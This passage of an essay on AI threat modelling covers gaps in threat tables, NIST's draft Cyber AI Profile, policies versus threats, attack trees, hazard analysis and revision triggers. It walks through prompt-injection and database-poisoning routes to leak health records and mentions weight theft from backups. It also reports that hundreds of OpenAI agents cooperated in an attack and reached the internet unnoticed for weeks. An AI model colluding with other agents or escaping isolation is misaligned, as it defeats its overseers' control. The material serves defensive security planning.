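Neither table has a place for harm without an attacker. If a stranger manipulates the healthcare assistant into recommending a dangerous dose, the event belongs under the first goal in Nagaraja and Bahsi. If the assistant recommends the same dose by mistake, the event fits nowhere in either table, although the harm to the patient is the same. This gap comes from the habit of starting with attackers, since the Common Criteria counts accidents and computer processes as threat agents and would allow an entry for the mistake.

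The threat tables also all leave out interactions among agents. This gap looks more serious since the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack that none of them could have carried out alone.

In a third example, *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 works on attacks and defenses for systems built on language models. They pay some attention to systems that change after release, covering agents as a type of use and continuous learning as a design choice. They state that they study attacks on these systems and not the consequences of misuse. But a company that copies a threat table from such a paper into its own documents may leave out that statement, and its readers would then mistake a list of attacks on the system for a list of everything that can go wrong.

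### Controls assumed by reference

A table can also list a threat but refer to protections that it doesn't describe. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) discusses a common example, the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply," which appeared in NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide to the cybersecurity risks of AI. In the draft, the phrase meant that NIST had found nothing specific to AI under a heading and that an organization's existing security program was sufficient.

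The phrase has a sensible purpose. People who worked with NIST on the guide felt strongly that it should build on existing practice instead of inventing a separate discipline. NIST gives the example that encrypting stored model weights is no different from encrypting any other stored data, so a special rule for weights would only add length.

Critics replied that the phrase is ambiguous and may obscure where AI changes the risk. Some wanted agreed minimum standards for matters such as agents' privileges and system records. Others noted that language models bring problems that standard controls do not cover, including prompt attacks and the theft of weights.

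Many companies follow the standard practice of keeping backups of important files in several places. This is good advice for customer records, but each extra copy of model weights is another target for theft. The outsider in the earlier theft example succeeded by finding a backup. Following an entry such as "loss of weights: standard practices apply" could therefore protect the weights against deletion while making them easier to steal.

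In April 2026, NIST's preferred replacement for the phrase was "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is an improvement because it reports the result of a search, so a reader can ask who searched and how thoroughly. But NIST's preferred definition still describes the existing program as sufficient for AI systems, within acceptable risk. NIST also offered a definition that would have reminded organizations to apply relevant safeguards to AI components, their connections with other systems, and the channels through which they produce output and take action. That reminder seems more useful in a problem definition because it gives someone a task.

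An author can make a claim in a threat table testable by naming the control, who is responsible for it and the evidence, though this takes longer to write. For example, "Standard practices protect the weights" becomes "the storage team keeps one encrypted backup in a vault with the same access rules as the original, and checks every month that no other copy exists".

### Policies instead of threats

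Albert Dorofeev argues that threat lists are always incomplete and that authors should instead write positive policies, which state what the system must ensure rather than what might go wrong.

The physiotherapy clinic from the section on network isolation shows why Dorofeev's approach is attractive. A single policy, "the assistant shall send appointment lists only to clinic staff", covers every way a stranger might obtain the week's appointments, including a hidden instruction in an email, a stolen password, a poisoned calendar invitation and any route that nobody has thought of. A table of these threats could never be complete. If a tester gets the appointments by a new trick, the system has failed, and nobody can object that the trick wasn't in the table. The policy also applies when the assistant sends the appointments to a stranger by mistake, which neither threat model in the comparison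 covers. The Common Criteria permits a specification with policies and no threats, so an author could adopt this approach under the current rules.

The main reply is that a policy doesn't show which attackers its author considered. For example, a reader couldn't tell from the three policies in the Windows 2000 profile that they were meant to stop only casual attempts. The appointment policy is also unclear, since it could mean that the assistant resists a curious patient or that it resists a determined criminal group.

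Dorofeev's side can partly answer that the author also chooses the band of attack potential the product must withstand, so the specification does record how much effort an attacker may spend. But the band doesn't identify the attacker or their starting point. An insider's theft can score in the lowest band because the insider already has access. A policy combined with "resists Moderate attacks" therefore doesn't show whether the author considered the receptionist, the software company's engineers, or only strangers on the internet.

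Policies can also be incomplete, because they cover only what their author thought to protect. If a clinic had ten policies about patient data and none about cost, an attacker could run up its bill without violating its specification.

Dorofeev is probably right that the policy should come first, because it covers unknown routes to a known harm and a list of threats can't. The list is still needed to specify how strong an attacker the policy has to withstand, and buyers can see where the protection ends from an explicit list of excluded attackers. With both in place, a threat missing from the list means that a tester has neglected one route to a breach, but a breach by that route still counts as a failure.

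### Attack trees for chains

People who write one threat per row tend to rate each row separately, so they can accept several minor weaknesses that together add up to a serious attack. An *attack tree* shows how weaknesses combine. It has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps toward it on the branches below. Some steps are alternatives, others must all be completed, and some must happen in a certain order.

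In a simple example from Nagaraja and Bahsi, the goal is to leak health records. The attacker first has to compromise the channel that carries prompts to the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then has to inject an instruction that works. The researchers rate how exploitable each step is with CVSS, a standard scale for software vulnerabilities. Invented probabilities make the logic easier to see. If an attacker has a 20% chance of succeeding as a malicious user and a 5% chance of intercepting traffic, independently, the chance of getting in by at least one route is

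1 − (1 − 0.20)(1 − 0.05) = 24%.

| Defense | Attacker gets in | Instruction works | Records leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 50% | 12% |
| Encryption that stops all interception | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| A filter that stops most injected instructions | 24% | 10% | 2.4% |

The filter helps much more because both routes pass through the step it protects. In their healthcare case, Nagaraja and Bahsi found that different kinds of attack often shared a few main paths and choke points like this one. A table that lists each threat separately wouldn't show where they are.

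An attack tree's estimate depends on which branches the tree includes. If the attacker could also plant text in an outside medical database that the assistant consults, with a 30% chance of success, the total chance of a leak without defenses would be about 23%, roughly double the estimate without that branch. The filter's 10% figure is also doubtful if it comes from a fixed set of test messages, because attackers adapt. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat defenses as making a step harder instead of removing it, which is a sensible precaution.

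### Hazard analysis for failures without an attacker

Safety engineers have a different starting point. They begin with the harm and ask how the whole system, including the people who run it, could bring it about. One common approach takes each action that a system can perform and asks four questions about it. Applied to the clinic's assistant, which answers patients and manages appointments, they might produce this:

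| Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| What if the assistant doesn't act? | A cancellation goes unanswered and the therapist waits for nobody |
| What if it acts when it shouldn't? | It sends one patient's treatment plan to another with the same surname |
| What if it acts too early, too late or in the wrong order? | It confirms an appointment before the therapist has accepted it |
| What if it stops too soon or continues too long? | It keeps sending reminders to the family of a patient who has died |

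None of these needs an attacker, though an attacker could cause some of them deliberately. The author can include the results in the problem definition by naming the assistant's own error as the threat agent. In the second case, the objective might be for the assistant to check a patient number before attaching any document.

Hazard analysis takes time, and its results depend on how well the analysts know how people actually use the system. If receptionists routinely approve the assistant's drafts without reading them, an analysis that counts their approval as a safeguard will be too optimistic. A general-purpose model also performs more kinds of action than anyone can analyze one by one. The method works best for a particular application with a limited set of tools, so the company that builds the application is usually better placed to use it than the model's developer.

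### Incidents and second opinions

An easy way to test an existing threat list is to look for the entry that would have covered each public incident. A 2025 list that assumed agents were isolated would have missed several incidents in 2026. When no entry covers an incident, the author should add the general problem as well as the specific one, since an entry about a single flawed package service wouldn't cover the next shared service.

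A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence. Suppose 20 developers each run a service for a year and none has its weights stolen. Even if they would have noticed every theft, the true rate could be as high as about 14% per developer per year, at 95% confidence. Thieves also try not to leave evidence, and companies may wait months before they disclose what they find.

Independent review can reveal gaps before anything happens, and it can provide a rough estimate of how many remain. Biologists count fish in a lake by marking a first catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Two teams can do something similar if they list threats without consulting each other. If the first finds 30, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

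(30 × 24) / 18 = 40.

Together the teams have found 36 different threats, so about four are probably still missing.

The estimate assumes that each threat is about equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. If both teams learned from the same OWASP list, they will find the same threats and miss the same ones, and the large overlap will make their work look nearly complete. Two drafts from one language model would have an extreme form of this problem. The second team should therefore have different backgrounds, not just different members, and could include a customer, a safety engineer or someone who handles complaints.

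A Common Criteria evaluation doesn't replace such a review. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, reconstructed an older edition of the standard as an argument that a product is secure and looked for weak steps. They reported 121 issues, 60 of which concerned missing or inadequate evidence. One was that the standard was meant to produce a clearly defined security problem but required no evidence that the definition was clear. Evaluators had to confirm only that the definition contained the required elements.

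One researcher without particular security expertise did the analysis. He left out the separate manual that laboratories follow, and the standard has since changed, so some of the issues may no longer apply. But Graydon and Kelly's suggested remedy for this one still makes sense. They suggest that evaluators judge whether the definition is clear enough, even if they sometimes disagree, because imperfect evidence is better than none.

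### Deciding when to revise

A list that was complete on the day someone signed it can be out of date a month later. An author can state in advance which events reopen which entries:

| Event | Entries to reopen |
|---|---|
| The assistant gets a new tool | Assumptions about connections; ways for data to leave |
| The developer changes the model or a filter | Every entry that relies on a test of the old version |
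| A new kind of customer signs up | Threat agents; the expected number of attempts |
| Someone publishes a cheaper attack | Attack potential scores |
| An assumption fails, even without damage | That assumption and every threat it helped to counter |

Each event that requires revising the threat table needs a named person to notice it and a deadline for the revision. Without these, a product team may add a calendar tool and the security team may first learn of it from an incident report.

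A trigger works only if someone has listed the event and detects it when it happens. OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet for weeks before the company's leaders understood what was happening, so a rule that began with "when isolation fails" would have taken effect late. Reviews on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, catch some of the changes that no trigger covers. But reviews take staff time, and the team running a service that changes weekly can't repeat the whole analysis every week. With the table, they can limit most revisions to a few entries.

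The developer of a certified product can add a threat to its internal list the day after learning of it, but the certified claim stays the same until a new evaluation. A buyer should therefore ask for both the certified list and the current internal one, and compare them.
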